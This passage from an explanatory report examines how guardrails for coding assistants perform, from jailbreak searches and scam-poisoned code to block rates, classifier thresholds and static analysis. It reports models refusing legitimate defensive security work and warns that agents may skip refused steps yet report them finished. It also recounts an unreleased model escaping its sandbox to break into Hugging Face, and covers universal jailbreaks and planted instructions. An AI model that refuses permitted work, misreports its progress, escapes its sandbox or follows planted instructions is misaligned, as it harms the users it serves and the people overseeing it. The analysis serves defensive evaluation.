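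Expert testers then spent 2,151 hours looking for prompts and answers that the monitor should have blocked but didn't. They submitted 279 reports. OpenAI accepted only reports that two expert labelers agreed with, which left 132, or about one confirmed miss for every 16 hours of work. More than half of the reports were rejected, another sign that experts disagree about borderline cases.

The 132 misses can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because the testers were searching for failures and OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts the monitor handled correctly. They show that an expert could find gaps within a few days without a universal jailbreak. OpenAI ran a separate search for universal jailbreaks, and in 1,375 hours testers found six that worked on all six sample requests. The UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It succeeded on about 78% of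 a set of forbidden requests when testers could try each request up to 200 times.

OpenAI's own testers used earlier Codex models, and the company changed both the monitor and the policy during or after the tests. It concluded that the reasoning model still needed strengthening and kept the confirmed misses as test cases for later versions.

OpenAI extended the same approach to a general-purpose model in March, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The security company NeuralTrust describes a two-stage monitor for GPT-5.6 that covers every conversation and works alongside activation classifiers. OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an AI chip.

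OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. This is an improvement in the model, and the overview gives no recall or precision for the monitor around it. The February figures still indicate how hard the borderline cases are, but they are a poor guide to the accuracy of OpenAI's current system.

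### Harmless requests that lead to malicious code

In November 2024 someone asked ChatGPT for a script to buy cryptocurrency on a popular trading site. The script sent the private key for the user's digital wallet to a web address that belonged to thieves. The user lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running it. Neither the user nor OpenAI intended any harm. The thieves had published convincing instructions for programmers on several well-known sites, and the address had apparently ended up in the model's training data.

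Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026), in *Scam2Prompt*, first released in September 2025, tested how easily this could happen again:

1. They started with two public databases of scam sites and found 28,570 pages that were still online.
2. A language model read the visible text of each page and wrote programming tasks that might plausibly use it.
3. Four other models, or in some cases the same one, wrote programs for those tasks.
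4. The researchers extracted every web address from the programs and checked it with three services that identify malicious sites. They counted a program as malicious if any service flagged an address in it.

On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address. The researchers then selected 1,377 tasks for which all four models had written malicious code. Three of the researchers had checked that such tasks were ordinary requests and not attempts to trick a model. Seven newer models produced malicious code on 12.9% to 47.3% of these tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, partly because it refused 40% of the requests. Of the programs it did write, 22% were malicious.

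These percentages don't measure the risk a typical developer faces, because every task began with a scam page and the 1,377 in the smaller set were the worst of them. About half concern cryptocurrency and related technology. Chen and colleagues warn that the rates on this smaller set are stress-test results, not estimates of what happens in normal use.

Each guardrail missed more than 90% of the malicious programs. Chen and colleagues used NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, with an NVIDIA safety classifier, to check both the requests and the code. It correctly blocked none of the requests, which were harmless, but it caught only 0 to 0.7% of the malicious programs, depending on which model had written them. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of 3,452 malicious programs, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 291, or 8.4%.

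Better training on code wouldn't necessarily make a classifier more accurate. If an assistant writes a function that fetches exchange rates from a web address, the code doesn't show whether the address belongs to a bank or to a thief imitating one, and the address's owner can change after the classifier is trained.

When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4o search the web and told it to check the safety of every address before returning its code, the share of malicious programs fell from 50% to 29%. They recommend a simpler remedy, extracting the addresses from the finished code and looking each one up in a database of known scams.

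Such a lookup is cheap and easy to add, but this test can't measure how well it would work. The researchers used lookup services to decide which programs were malicious, so the same services would catch all of them by definition. A new scam that no service had listed would count as harmless. The databases are useful but incomplete, since the researchers reported many scam sites during the project that were missing from the original databases, and the maintainers of one database confirmed 62 of them.

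### A classifier for programming courses

A university that offers students a coding assistant defines harm differently, because a request like "Write the solution to homework 5" is ordinary work in an office but may be cheating in a classroom. *CodeGuard* (Raihan, Erdachew and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this setting with the labels irrelevant to the course, relevant and safe, and relevant but unsafe. The unsafe category, based partly on the rules in 18 course outlines from 12 universities, includes malware, attacks on computers, plagiarism and requests to correct graded work.

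Existing systems did poorly when Raihan and colleagues tested them. Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, given a description of the task and one example for each label, had F1 scores of 0.64 and 0.62. Llama Guard scored 0.60 and NVIDIA's guardrail 0.57, while random guessing would have scored 0.33. The researchers then trained a small classifier, PromptShield, on 6,000 of their own examples. It scored 0.93 with only 125 million parameters, far fewer than the larger models have.

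The result is good evidence that a classifier needs to know the rules it is supposed to apply. Llama Guard's developers had no reason to teach it about homework. But the score of 0.93 probably overstates how well PromptShield would do with real students, because the examples for the three labels came from different sources. The irrelevant prompts came from general collections of instructions, the safe ones came from programming exercises, and two language models without safety training wrote the unsafe ones. PromptShield could have learned to recognize the style of those two models as well as the content of the requests. The test examples came from the same sources, so they wouldn't reveal this.

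Some of the labels were also wrong. Students on the research team checked 1,000 of the prompts by hand and moved 23 of the 250 "unsafe" prompts to the safe category. This corrected the test set, but the researchers checked only that sample, so roughly one in eleven of the unsafe examples used for training may also have been harmless.

PromptShield also reads only about the first 128 tokens of a prompt. That is enough for a short question, but a student who pastes in a page of code and asks for help at the end would get a decision based on the code alone. Raihan and colleagues haven't yet tested the classifier in a classroom.

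### Why the scores can't be ranked together

A guardrail with a recall of 89% in one of these tests isn't necessarily better than one with a recall of 56% in another. The tests count different things as harmful, and they contain different proportions of harmful material:

| Source | What counts as harmful | Harmful share of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, insecure code | A hidden security mistake, or a request that leads to one | About half |
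| OpenAI, reasoning monitor | High-risk dual use and harmful actions | Not published |
| Chen and colleagues, moderation service and Llama Guard 3 | Code with a known malicious web address | All of the code reported on |
| Raihan and colleagues | Requests that break course rules, including dangerous ones | 23% |

Whether a request should be blocked can therefore depend on the test. CodeGuard classes scanning a network for available services as unsafe, but the same activity often counts as low-risk under Anthropic's rules. A request to find every error in a student's web project is cheating under CodeGuard's rules if the project is graded, but customers expect a commercial coding assistant to help with debugging.

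The proportion of harmful material matters most for precision. Suppose OpenAI's difficult test contained 100 harmful prompts and 400 harmless ones. To reach the published recall and the published precision of 37.1%, the monitor would have had to flag 78 harmful prompts and 132 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 33%. With 1,900 harmless prompts, the same 132 false flags would mean a rate of only 7%, and the precision would be the same. Without knowing the mix, nobody can work out how often the monitor flagged harmless prompts even in the test, let alone in normal use.

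In the test of malicious web addresses, the reported results for OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard 3 cover only malicious programs, so they show how much the guardrails missed but not how often they would have flagged safe code. A guardrail that blocked every program containing a web address would have had a recall of 100%.

None of the four tests measures the total harm that gets past a guardrail in real use. Measuring it would require experts to judge a random sample of real conversations, including ones the guardrail let through. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, they would have to read about a million to find 100. A company can make this easier by concentrating on suspicious accounts, but then the sample is no longer random.

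### A million requests

The shop's guardrail raised mostly false alarms because only 20 of its 1,000 requests were harmful. In an invented example where harmful requests are even rarer, a coding assistant receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its guardrail has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, much better than any guardrail did on insecure code in POLY-GUARD.

- It catches 90 of the 100 harmful requests and misses ten.
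- It flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, or 9,999.
- It raises 10,089 flags in all, and 90 of them are correct. Its precision is 0.9%, or about one correct flag in 112.

If a person spent five minutes on each flag, checking them all would take about 840 hours. To make half of the flags correct, the company would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.009%, or one harmless request in 11,000. Raising recall would hardly help, because at the current false positive rate, even a guardrail that caught all 100 harmful requests would have a precision of only 1%.

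The best weapons classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested would refuse no more than about 500 requests in a million, though cyber requests are harder to screen.

A second stage can also help. If a slower model reviews the 10,089 flags, confirming 90% of the correct ones and rejecting 99% of the false ones, 81 correct flags and 100 false ones remain, for a precision of 45%. However, the system then misses 19 harmful requests instead of ten. The calculation also assumes that the second model judges flagged requests as accurately as any others. In practice, the requests that a first classifier misjudges tend to be confusing ones, and on OpenAI's own collection of confusing cases, most of its reasoning model's flags were wrong.

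With only the first stage, about ten of the shop's 1,000 monthly requests would be false alarms. If its requests were harmful as rarely as those in the example, it would receive one harmful request every ten months.

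## False alarms for developers and security staff

In the example of a million requests, a guardrail with a 1% false positive rate would interrupt the shop's developer about ten times a month. It would interrupt a malware analyst much more often, because nearly everything the analyst types resembles part of an attack. Some of these interruptions are mistakes, but others happen because AI companies deliberately set their classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless.

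### The safety margin

A classifier usually gives each request a score, such as an estimated probability that it is harmful, and the company chooses the score at which blocking begins. Suppose that letting a harmful request through does H units of damage and blocking a harmless one does C units. If a request has probability p of being harmful, blocking it does less expected damage than allowing it when

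p × H > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as p > C / (C + H). If a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should block every request with a probability above 1%, even though 99 out of 100 requests just above that line are harmless. The safety margin is the band from that line up to the point where a request is more likely than not to be harmful.

Nobody can reliably estimate H for cyberattacks, so the size of the margin is a matter of judgment. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so that a request has to "look very clearly safe" to get through. The company expected this to frustrate users but accepted that so it could give the public the model's other abilities.

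The margin also limits what a jailbreak can achieve. A user who makes a request look slightly safer may get it past the classifier if it is probably harmless, but a plainly dangerous request still scores high enough to be blocked. Anthropic classed all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor ones of this kind.

As a filter gets stricter, each extra attack it catches tends to cost more false alarms. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* gives an idea of how steep the cost can be. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested the filters of three AI platforms, which it did not name, before March 10, 2025. The team turned on every safety filter at its strictest setting, then sent each platform 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks that had worked before. The input filters blocked these numbers:

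| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked | Code reviews among them | Jailbreaks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 65 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 112 |
| 3 | 131 | 25 | 114 |

Platform 3 stopped two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but also blocked 125 more harmless prompts. These are different products, so a company that tightened its own filter might block more or fewer harmless prompts for each extra jailbreak it stopped.

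Code reviews were the only harmless prompts that the first two platforms blocked. One blocked prompt contained a Python script that draws charts of a model's internal data. Unit 42 suspects that the filters misclassified ordinary programming words or formatting as an attack. Platform 3 blocked 95 math questions as well as code reviews.

### Claude Fable 5 from June to November

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, after doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. At launch, Anthropic said a fallback model took over in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. That figure covers biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity.

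Blocks are not spread evenly across users. Someone building a recipe app may never see one, while someone who investigates break-ins may see several a day. An average hides this difference. If blocks fell at random and each session had 20 requests, a rate of 5% of sessions would mean about one blocked request in 400 for every user.

On June 12 the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

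The new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

The benefit to developers is debatable. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The classifier therefore blocked a technique that had given attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. The best argument for the classifier is that a technique for getting past it might later work on something more dangerous, and a known technique is easier to block early. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles others.

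Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. It had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing across the company's chat, coding and office products, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

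#### What a fall in blocks proves

Suppose Fable 5.1 blocked 1,000 cyber requests in some period, and 20 of them were really harmful. A 60% fall leaves 400 blocks. At least two very different classifiers could produce that total (the figures are invented):

| | Old classifier | More accurate classifier | Looser classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 980 | 380 | 395 |
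| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |

Developers would notice almost no difference between the last two columns, but the looser classifier lets through 15 attacks that the old one stopped. Harmful requests are such a small share of the total that a count of blocks is nearly useless for estimating recall. To measure recall, testers would have to run the same attacks on both versions. The 60% figure doesn't support Anthropic's claim about robustness, though the claim may well be right.

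Even as a measure of convenience, the figure has limits. Blocks can fall because the users or their habits have changed. Anthropic recently expanded the program that gives verified organizations access to Mythos, and security staff who move there stop sending their hardest requests to Fable. Other users learn which wording gets blocked and avoid it. The comparison also starts from Fable 5.1, so it doesn't show how much better off developers are than they were in June or July.

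Still, a drop this large probably means that a lot of ordinary work now gets through. If harmful requests are as rare as they seem, most of the 600 blocks eliminated in the example must have been false alarms, whichever classifier was responsible.

### Refusals by the model itself

A model can also decline a request because of its own refusal training, with no classifier involved. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens to people defending computers. Its 2,390 prompts all came from authorized defensive work at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems against professional attackers.

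The researchers tested three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. They searched the answers for typical refusal phrases, and counted an answer as a refusal if it declined outright, referred the user elsewhere ("I'd recommend consulting a professional") or gave only generic advice. By this broad definition, the models refused 12.2% of the time overall, with Claude at 19.5%, GPT-4o at 10.2% and Llama at 6.6%.

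The models refused most often in some of the most urgent work. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing off ways into a computer before an attacker uses them. They refused 34.3% of requests about malware analysis, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% about responding to an incident. They refused no requests about log analysis.

Campbell and colleagues also compared prompts that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" with prompts that didn't, and prompts that mentioned authorization, such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), with prompts that didn't:

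| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| Without security vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With security vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without a statement of authorization | 11.6% |
| With a statement of authorization | 21.8% |
| With security vocabulary but no statement of authorization | 28.7% |
| With both | 50.0% |

Prompts with security vocabulary were refused 2.72 times as often as prompts without it. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups of prompts as equivalent in meaning, but the students wrote them for whatever they were doing at the time. Someone who types "payload" is more likely to be analyzing malware than reading a log, so the task may explain part of the difference.

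The percentages also imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained the listed words, and that roughly seven in eight refusals were responses to prompts without them. The 50% figure appears to be based on about ten prompts, which is too few to be reliable.

Another test suggests that the models react to more than a list of words. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict which prompts a model would refuse. Classifiers that used only the presence of security words and statements of authorization scored 0.572, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers that used a numerical summary of the prompt's whole meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to refuse requests that are generally similar to harmful ones, and defenders ask questions similar to those attackers ask.

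#### Why saying "I'm authorized" can backfire

Attackers often pretend to be security researchers, as the group that used Claude Code in 2025 did. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may therefore have learned to associate claims of authorization with jailbreaks, which is a plausible reason for the seemingly perverse finding. They also suggest that the claim may simply alert the model that the request is sensitive.

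When refused prompts were reworded to remove the statement of authorization, the refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the table because the task stays the same. But models don't always answer the same way twice, so asking again would probably have turned some refusals into answers. Resending the refused prompts unchanged would show how much of the drop came from the rewording.

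A model is right to give little weight to a claim that anyone can type. Treating the claim as a reason for suspicion is harder to justify, since honest defenders have good reason to explain what they are doing. Campbell and colleagues warn that such suspicion could matter more for AI agents, whose standing instructions often describe them as authorized to analyze threats. A person can rephrase a refused question, but an agent may skip the refused step and report that it has finished. The warning about agents is a prediction, since the study covered only single questions and answers.

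#### A vetted partner still got refusals

These results are for models two years old, but newer ones have also refused defenders. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. One partner, Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, ran the model on more than 50 of its own repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model refused some legitimate requests, even though it lacked the extra safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models.

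In one case the model refused to look for flaws in a project, then agreed after a change to the project's setup that didn't touch the code in question. In another, it found and confirmed several serious memory errors but refused to write a program demonstrating them. It gave a different answer when Cloudflare framed the request differently.

Refusing to demonstrate a flaw matters because AI tools report many flaws that turn out not to be real. A working demonstration proves that a flaw exists, so engineers can fix it without hours of checking first. The same demonstration would also save an attacker work, which is why Anthropic's classifiers block exploit writing on Fable 5.

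Cloudflare concluded that the model's own refusals were too inconsistent to serve as a complete safety boundary, and that public models need additional safeguards. Campbell and colleagues emphasize the harm that refusals do to defenders. These positions are compatible because a refusal that depends on phrasing can block an honest engineer who asks only once, yet fail to stop an attacker who keeps rewording the request.

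The remedy for a refusal depends on which system caused it. A company can adjust a classifier's threshold or turn the classifier off for a trusted customer, but neither step changes what the model itself has learned to decline. Cloudflare, for example, had special access and still ran into refusals.

### An investigation that hosted models blocked

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agent uploaded a malicious dataset, used it to run code on one of the company's servers, and collected credentials that let it move into other systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the security team tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events.

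The team first sent the material to leading commercial models. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. Running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, the team finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days, and kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

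Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reported that the choice of a Chinese model drew even more attention than the break-in. Hugging Face did not name the models that had failed, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. If so, the blocks were errors by Anthropic's own standards, because the list of cyber uses it published that month classes log analysis and incident response as benign.

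The attacker turned out to be an unreleased OpenAI model. *The safety penalty*, published in August by Talos, the threat research group of the technology company Cisco, says that the model escaped from its sandbox during a test that OpenAI ran with the guardrails deliberately removed. Talos uses "safety penalty" to mean the time that defenders lose when guardrails stop legitimate work, and argues that attackers avoid this delay because they can choose models with few restrictions.

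The size of this asymmetry depends on how good the unrestricted models are. If they are nearly as capable as the restricted ones, guardrails mostly inconvenience honest people. But if the restricted models are much better at attacks, some inconvenience is worth accepting to keep that advantage away from criminals. Cisco Talos thinks open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. But Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model, and if so, Fable 5's classifiers still had an advantage to protect.

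Krell, a security practitioner at Suzu Labs, told SC Media that he still used the older Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models' guardrails increasingly blocked legitimate analysis. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, as saying there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform. Sacks cited 15 serious bugs that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had fixed after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. That example comes from one developer, so it doesn't show how common overblocking is.

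Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised security teams to prepare for emergencies by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. Cisco Talos recommends that companies also measure how often their models refuse requests. A team could do this by running a few hundred requests from past investigations every time its provider changes a model. The refusal rate would be more useful if the team recorded whether each refusal came from the model or from a classifier, where the provider shows this.

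### What a block can reveal about code

A block may also contain useful information. *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, published by the security company CrowdStrike in October 2026, proposes "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery", in which defenders treat a guardrail's reaction as a sign of a possible problem.

Suppose a company asks an assistant to review 1,000 files, ten of which have a serious flaw. The guardrail blocks the review of 30% of the flawed files, perhaps because the answer begins to describe an exploit, and 3% of the others. It therefore blocks three flawed files and about 30 sound ones. About one in 11 blocked files has a serious flaw, compared with one in 100 overall, so engineers with limited time could reasonably start with the blocked files.

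The method fails if the guardrail reacts mainly to alarming words. A file with "exploit" in a comment would then go to the top of the list, ahead of a careless database query that contains no such words. Seven of the ten flawed files in the example cause no block, so a company shouldn't assume that an unblocked file is safe. An attacker who has a copy of the code can also run the same test.

### Sending a blocked request to another model

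When Fable 5's classifier blocks a cyber request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. For much everyday work, this makes little difference. A developer who asks why a login form rejects valid passwords probably doesn't need the strongest model, and an answer from a slightly weaker one is far more useful than a refusal. Fallback therefore lets a company keep a wide safety margin while still answering users whose harmless requests are blocked.

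Switching to a fallback model helps least with difficult defensive work, where the stronger model's ability is the reason for using it. The fallback model also has its own refusal training. If both Opus and Fable really failed Hugging Face's investigators, switching between them would not have solved the problem. The gap in ability between the two models can also widen as the main model improves. According to Pogorelec, Fable 5.2 still sends blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8, while biology requests go to the newer Opus 5.

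Fallback does nothing about attacks that the classifier misses. Alfredo Hickman, security chief at the company Kai, told Enterprise Security Tech that the safeguard becomes "a detection problem rather than a capability problem". The model still has the dangerous ability, so the safeguard depends on noticing when someone is using it. Forrester also raises the concern that businesses come to depend on a control they don't operate. Anthropic can change the classifier overnight, and an automated process that had been working may start getting weaker answers.

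Customers can build their own fallback. Cisco Talos describes a gateway that detects when a commercial model refuses a prompt and sends that prompt to a smaller, unrestricted model the customer controls. The customer then has two systems to maintain, and the smaller model may interpret a prompt differently. Running everything in-house avoids this inconsistency, but the hardware is expensive and can take months to obtain. Cisco Talos also suggests that companies in the same industry could share an unrestricted model, although they would have to agree on rules for it and might all need it at once during a widespread attack.

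A gateway that forwards every refused request to an unrestricted model is dangerous because some refusals are correct. For example, if a planted instruction led an assistant to request something harmful, the unrestricted model would carry out the request. A safer design would forward only requests from the security team and keep the unrestricted model away from tools that can change live systems.

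### Retraining the classifier

Only a more accurate classifier can reduce false alarms without giving some users less protection or a weaker model. Besides the change in Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an update that made the biology classifier trigger on many fewer harmless requests than at launch. Biology is easier in one respect, because most programmers never ask about it, while nearly every program involves security.

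Retraining can also make things worse for users, as it did with the July classifier. The classifier had to learn to block a technique for finding flaws, and a request to find a flaw can look almost the same as a request to find a bug. The remedy is to include a lot of ordinary debugging in the training and test data, so that the company can measure how often the classifier wrongly blocks developers before releasing it.

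Reducing false alarms requires realistic examples, and the most useful are conversations the classifier wrongly blocked. These may contain customers' private code or details of a break-in, so a company that collects them needs permission, secure storage and experts to label them. If it relies only on volunteers, it may hear mostly from confident professionals and learn little about the students or small businesses that gave up after the first block.

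More training also can't supply facts that the prompt leaves out, such as whether a penetration tester really has the client's permission.

### Monitoring accounts over time

A company can let more individual requests through if it also looks for patterns across an account. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and an attacker is twice as likely as an ordinary developer to make each of ten requests. One such request raises the probability that the account belongs to an attacker from 0.01% to about 0.02%. Ten of them, if they are independent, multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise the probability to about 9%, which is enough to justify a closer look.

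OpenAI keeps records of this kind for each account, and Anthropic uses offline monitoring, which examines conversations after they happen. The main advantage for developers is that one odd question needn't interrupt their work, but the main drawback is that monitoring may detect an attack only after the model has helped with it.

The calculation also produces false alarms for security staff. A malware analyst asks questions that look suspicious all day, so the analyst's score rises just as an attacker's does. Ten such questions help to distinguish an attacker from a web developer, but not from an analyst. Wrongly flagging an account also does more harm than wrongly refusing one answer, because the analyst may lose the whole account, possibly in the middle of an investigation.

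Monitoring requires the company to keep information about what people ask, and sometimes to have employees read it. That information can include a programmer's unreleased products or the files of a victim whose case an investigator is working on. Hugging Face counted it as a benefit that its investigation data never left its own systems. A company can limit the intrusion by storing risk scores instead of full conversations, but a reviewer then has less evidence to clear an innocent user.

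A thief who takes over an old account with a clean record also benefits from that record. The company may notice a sudden change in behavior, but legitimate developers' behavior can also change when they switch projects. A web programmer who starts asking about malware may have a new job in security.

### Verifying who is asking

Verified access gives a guardrail some of the information that a prompt can't. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from someone about to repair the code or from someone about to attack a system that runs it. OpenAI acknowledges that restrictions have caused friction for people working in good faith, and the program is meant to reduce it. Security teams that need even more permissive models can express interest in an invitation-only tier, but they must still follow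 OpenAI's rules against stealing data, making malware and testing systems without permission.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program works mainly through a choice of model, since organizations apply to use Mythos instead of Fable.

An account check is the strongest remedy for professional defenders because it avoids the problem Campbell and colleagues found with statements of authorization. Anyone can type a false claim, but an account check happens outside the conversation, so an attacker can't pass it by choosing better words. It also lets a company keep a wide safety margin for the general public without applying it to everyone.

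But verification establishes who the user is, not what they currently have permission to do. A licensed penetration tester can attack the wrong company, by mistake or on purpose. Verification makes such a person easier to identify afterward, which should deter some misuse. To prevent it, the AI company would have to check individual contracts, which would be slow and would expose the names of the tester's clients.

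#### Who gets in

Large organizations qualify more easily. About 200 organizations had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing before the June launch, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Cisco's *Shields up* reports that the company has both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The students in the cyber defense competition, or a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program, would have more trouble showing that they should have access. Forrester points out that using Mythos takes money as well as approval, and expects the gap between rich and poor defenders to grow.

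OpenAI committed $10 million in model credits to defensive security work and looked for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. This helps capable people who lack money, but not people who have yet to build a record. Anthropic has a partial answer in Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and tracks whether they have been fixed. Pogorelec reports that Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through it without joining the verification program. Restricting the task lets more customers benefit from the stronger model, though individuals and small groups without an enterprise contract still lack access.

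Access can also depend on nationality. The June export order showed that a government can impose such a rule quickly and that an AI company may struggle to apply it. A company that had verified every user's nationality could have kept the service running for Americans, but it would have had to collect that information from millions of people who wanted help with ordinary programming.

#### What happens if someone steals the account

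Verified accounts attract thieves because they have fewer restrictions. Someone who steals a security researcher's password or takes over a logged-in computer gets the researcher's permissions, so the guardrail may allow requests it would block from an unverified user. An AI agent working under the account creates a similar risk without any theft, because a planted instruction can make the agent misuse permissions the researcher obtained honestly.

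Companies can reduce the danger by requiring a physical security key, limiting access to registered devices and asking for confirmation before unusually risky work. They can also give each project its own permissions that expire when the job ends, so a stolen account gives access to less. Each step brings back some of the friction that verification was supposed to remove, and an investigator who loses a security key during a break-in may be locked out when they most need access.

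## Checking code without running it

A guardrail can also check the code itself, regardless of who is logged in. Many software companies already do this with static analysis, mainly to find programmers' mistakes. It is usually fast enough to run on every change.

### From matching text to following data

Suppose the shop doesn't want customers' email addresses in its log, where any employee can read them, so it has a rule that no program may print one. This draft breaks the rule:

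```
# Reminder: never print(order.email)
address = order.email
label = address.lower()
total = len(orders)
print(total)
print(label)
```

The simplest analyzer searches for a text pattern, here "print(order.email)". It wrongly reports the comment on the first line and misses the last line, which prints the address in lower case. A text classifier that relies on wording could make the same two mistakes. Pattern matching is very fast, though, and works on any text, including broken or incomplete code.

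A better analyzer first parses the program, breaking it into grammatical parts and arranging them in a syntax tree. The tree for the last line contains a call to the function print, with the variable label as its input. Comments aren't part of the tree, so the false alarm on the first line disappears. Extra spaces no longer matter either, and a single rule can cover the email field of any object, whatever the object's name. But the rule still misses the last line, because nothing in that part of the tree refers to an email address.

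To catch it, the analyzer has to follow the data. The rule now names a source, the email field, and a use that it forbids, printing. The analyzer marks whatever comes from the source and works through the program:

1. The second line copies the email field into address, so address is marked.
2. The third line makes a lower-case copy of address, so label is marked too.
3. The fourth line counts the orders without using an address, so total is unmarked.
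4. The program may print total, but printing label breaks the rule.

Programmers call this taint analysis. It can also find the careless database query, with the web form as the source and the query as the forbidden use.

The analyzer also needs information about what each function does to the data. If the third line called a function that replaced every letter with an asterisk, printing the result would be harmless, but the analyzer would raise an alarm unless someone had listed that function as safe. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which FlowDroid, a mature taint analyzer, both raised false alarms and missed real leaks because its fixed lists didn't suit the applications it examined.

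Popular tools for checking code without running it vary in how much they analyze. Bandit builds a syntax tree of a Python program and runs security checks on it. Semgrep uses rules that follow the code's syntax. CodeQL stores the code in a database and can follow data from one function to another.

### CodeShield's rules

CodeShield, the static analyzer in Meta's LlamaFirewall, uses Semgrep rules and text patterns. According to Meta's *CodeShield*, the tool supports eight programming languages and covers more than 50 types of weakness, such as outdated methods of scrambling passwords.

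CodeShield first runs a quick scan, which takes less than 100 milliseconds. If the scan finds a possible problem, CodeShield runs a fuller analysis, which takes about 300 milliseconds. In Meta's own use, the quick scan is enough in about 90% of cases, and the typical total delay is under 70 milliseconds, so most developers would not notice the check.

*LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026) cites the LlamaFirewall paper's accuracy figures, 96% precision and 79% recall. Meta had published the same figures in December 2023 for an earlier tool, the Insecure Code Detector, which Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) describe in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*. Like the later tool, it combined Semgrep rules with text patterns and covered eight languages, so the figures probably come from the same test. For that test, the researchers hand-labeled 50 model-written programs or fragments in each language,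 about 400 in all.

The test probably overstates how many mistakes the rules would catch in ordinary work. The researchers built their prompts from open-source code in which the detector had already found a mistake, so the models' answers were likely to contain the kinds of mistakes that the rules cover and unlikely to contain others.

CodeShield looks for insecure code, not malicious code. A program that copies an office's files to a thief's account may contain no insecure lines, so it would pass, while a beginner's harmless web form might be flagged for security mistakes. Bhatt and colleagues therefore tested separately whether models would help attackers, using openly malicious requests and a language model to judge the answers.

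Meta lists malicious code caused by prompt injection among the risks that CodeShield addresses, but only when it is used with other scanners. CodeShield can help when a planted instruction makes the assistant write code that CodeShield's rules flag, such as a command built from unchecked input. If the instruction leads to well-written code that sends data to the wrong place, another check has to catch it.

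### When part of the program is missing

An assistant's answer arrives a little at a time, and even the finished answer is often only a fragment of code. A parser can't build a normal tree from `print(label` because the closing parenthesis is missing. As Lunghi and colleagues point out, an analyzer reports nothing on code that doesn't parse, so an empty report can mean that the tool never examined the code. A guardrail should record unparsed code as a failed check. Meta designed the Insecure Code Detector to handle incomplete code, partly by matching text patterns, but pattern matching brings back the errors that parsing removes.

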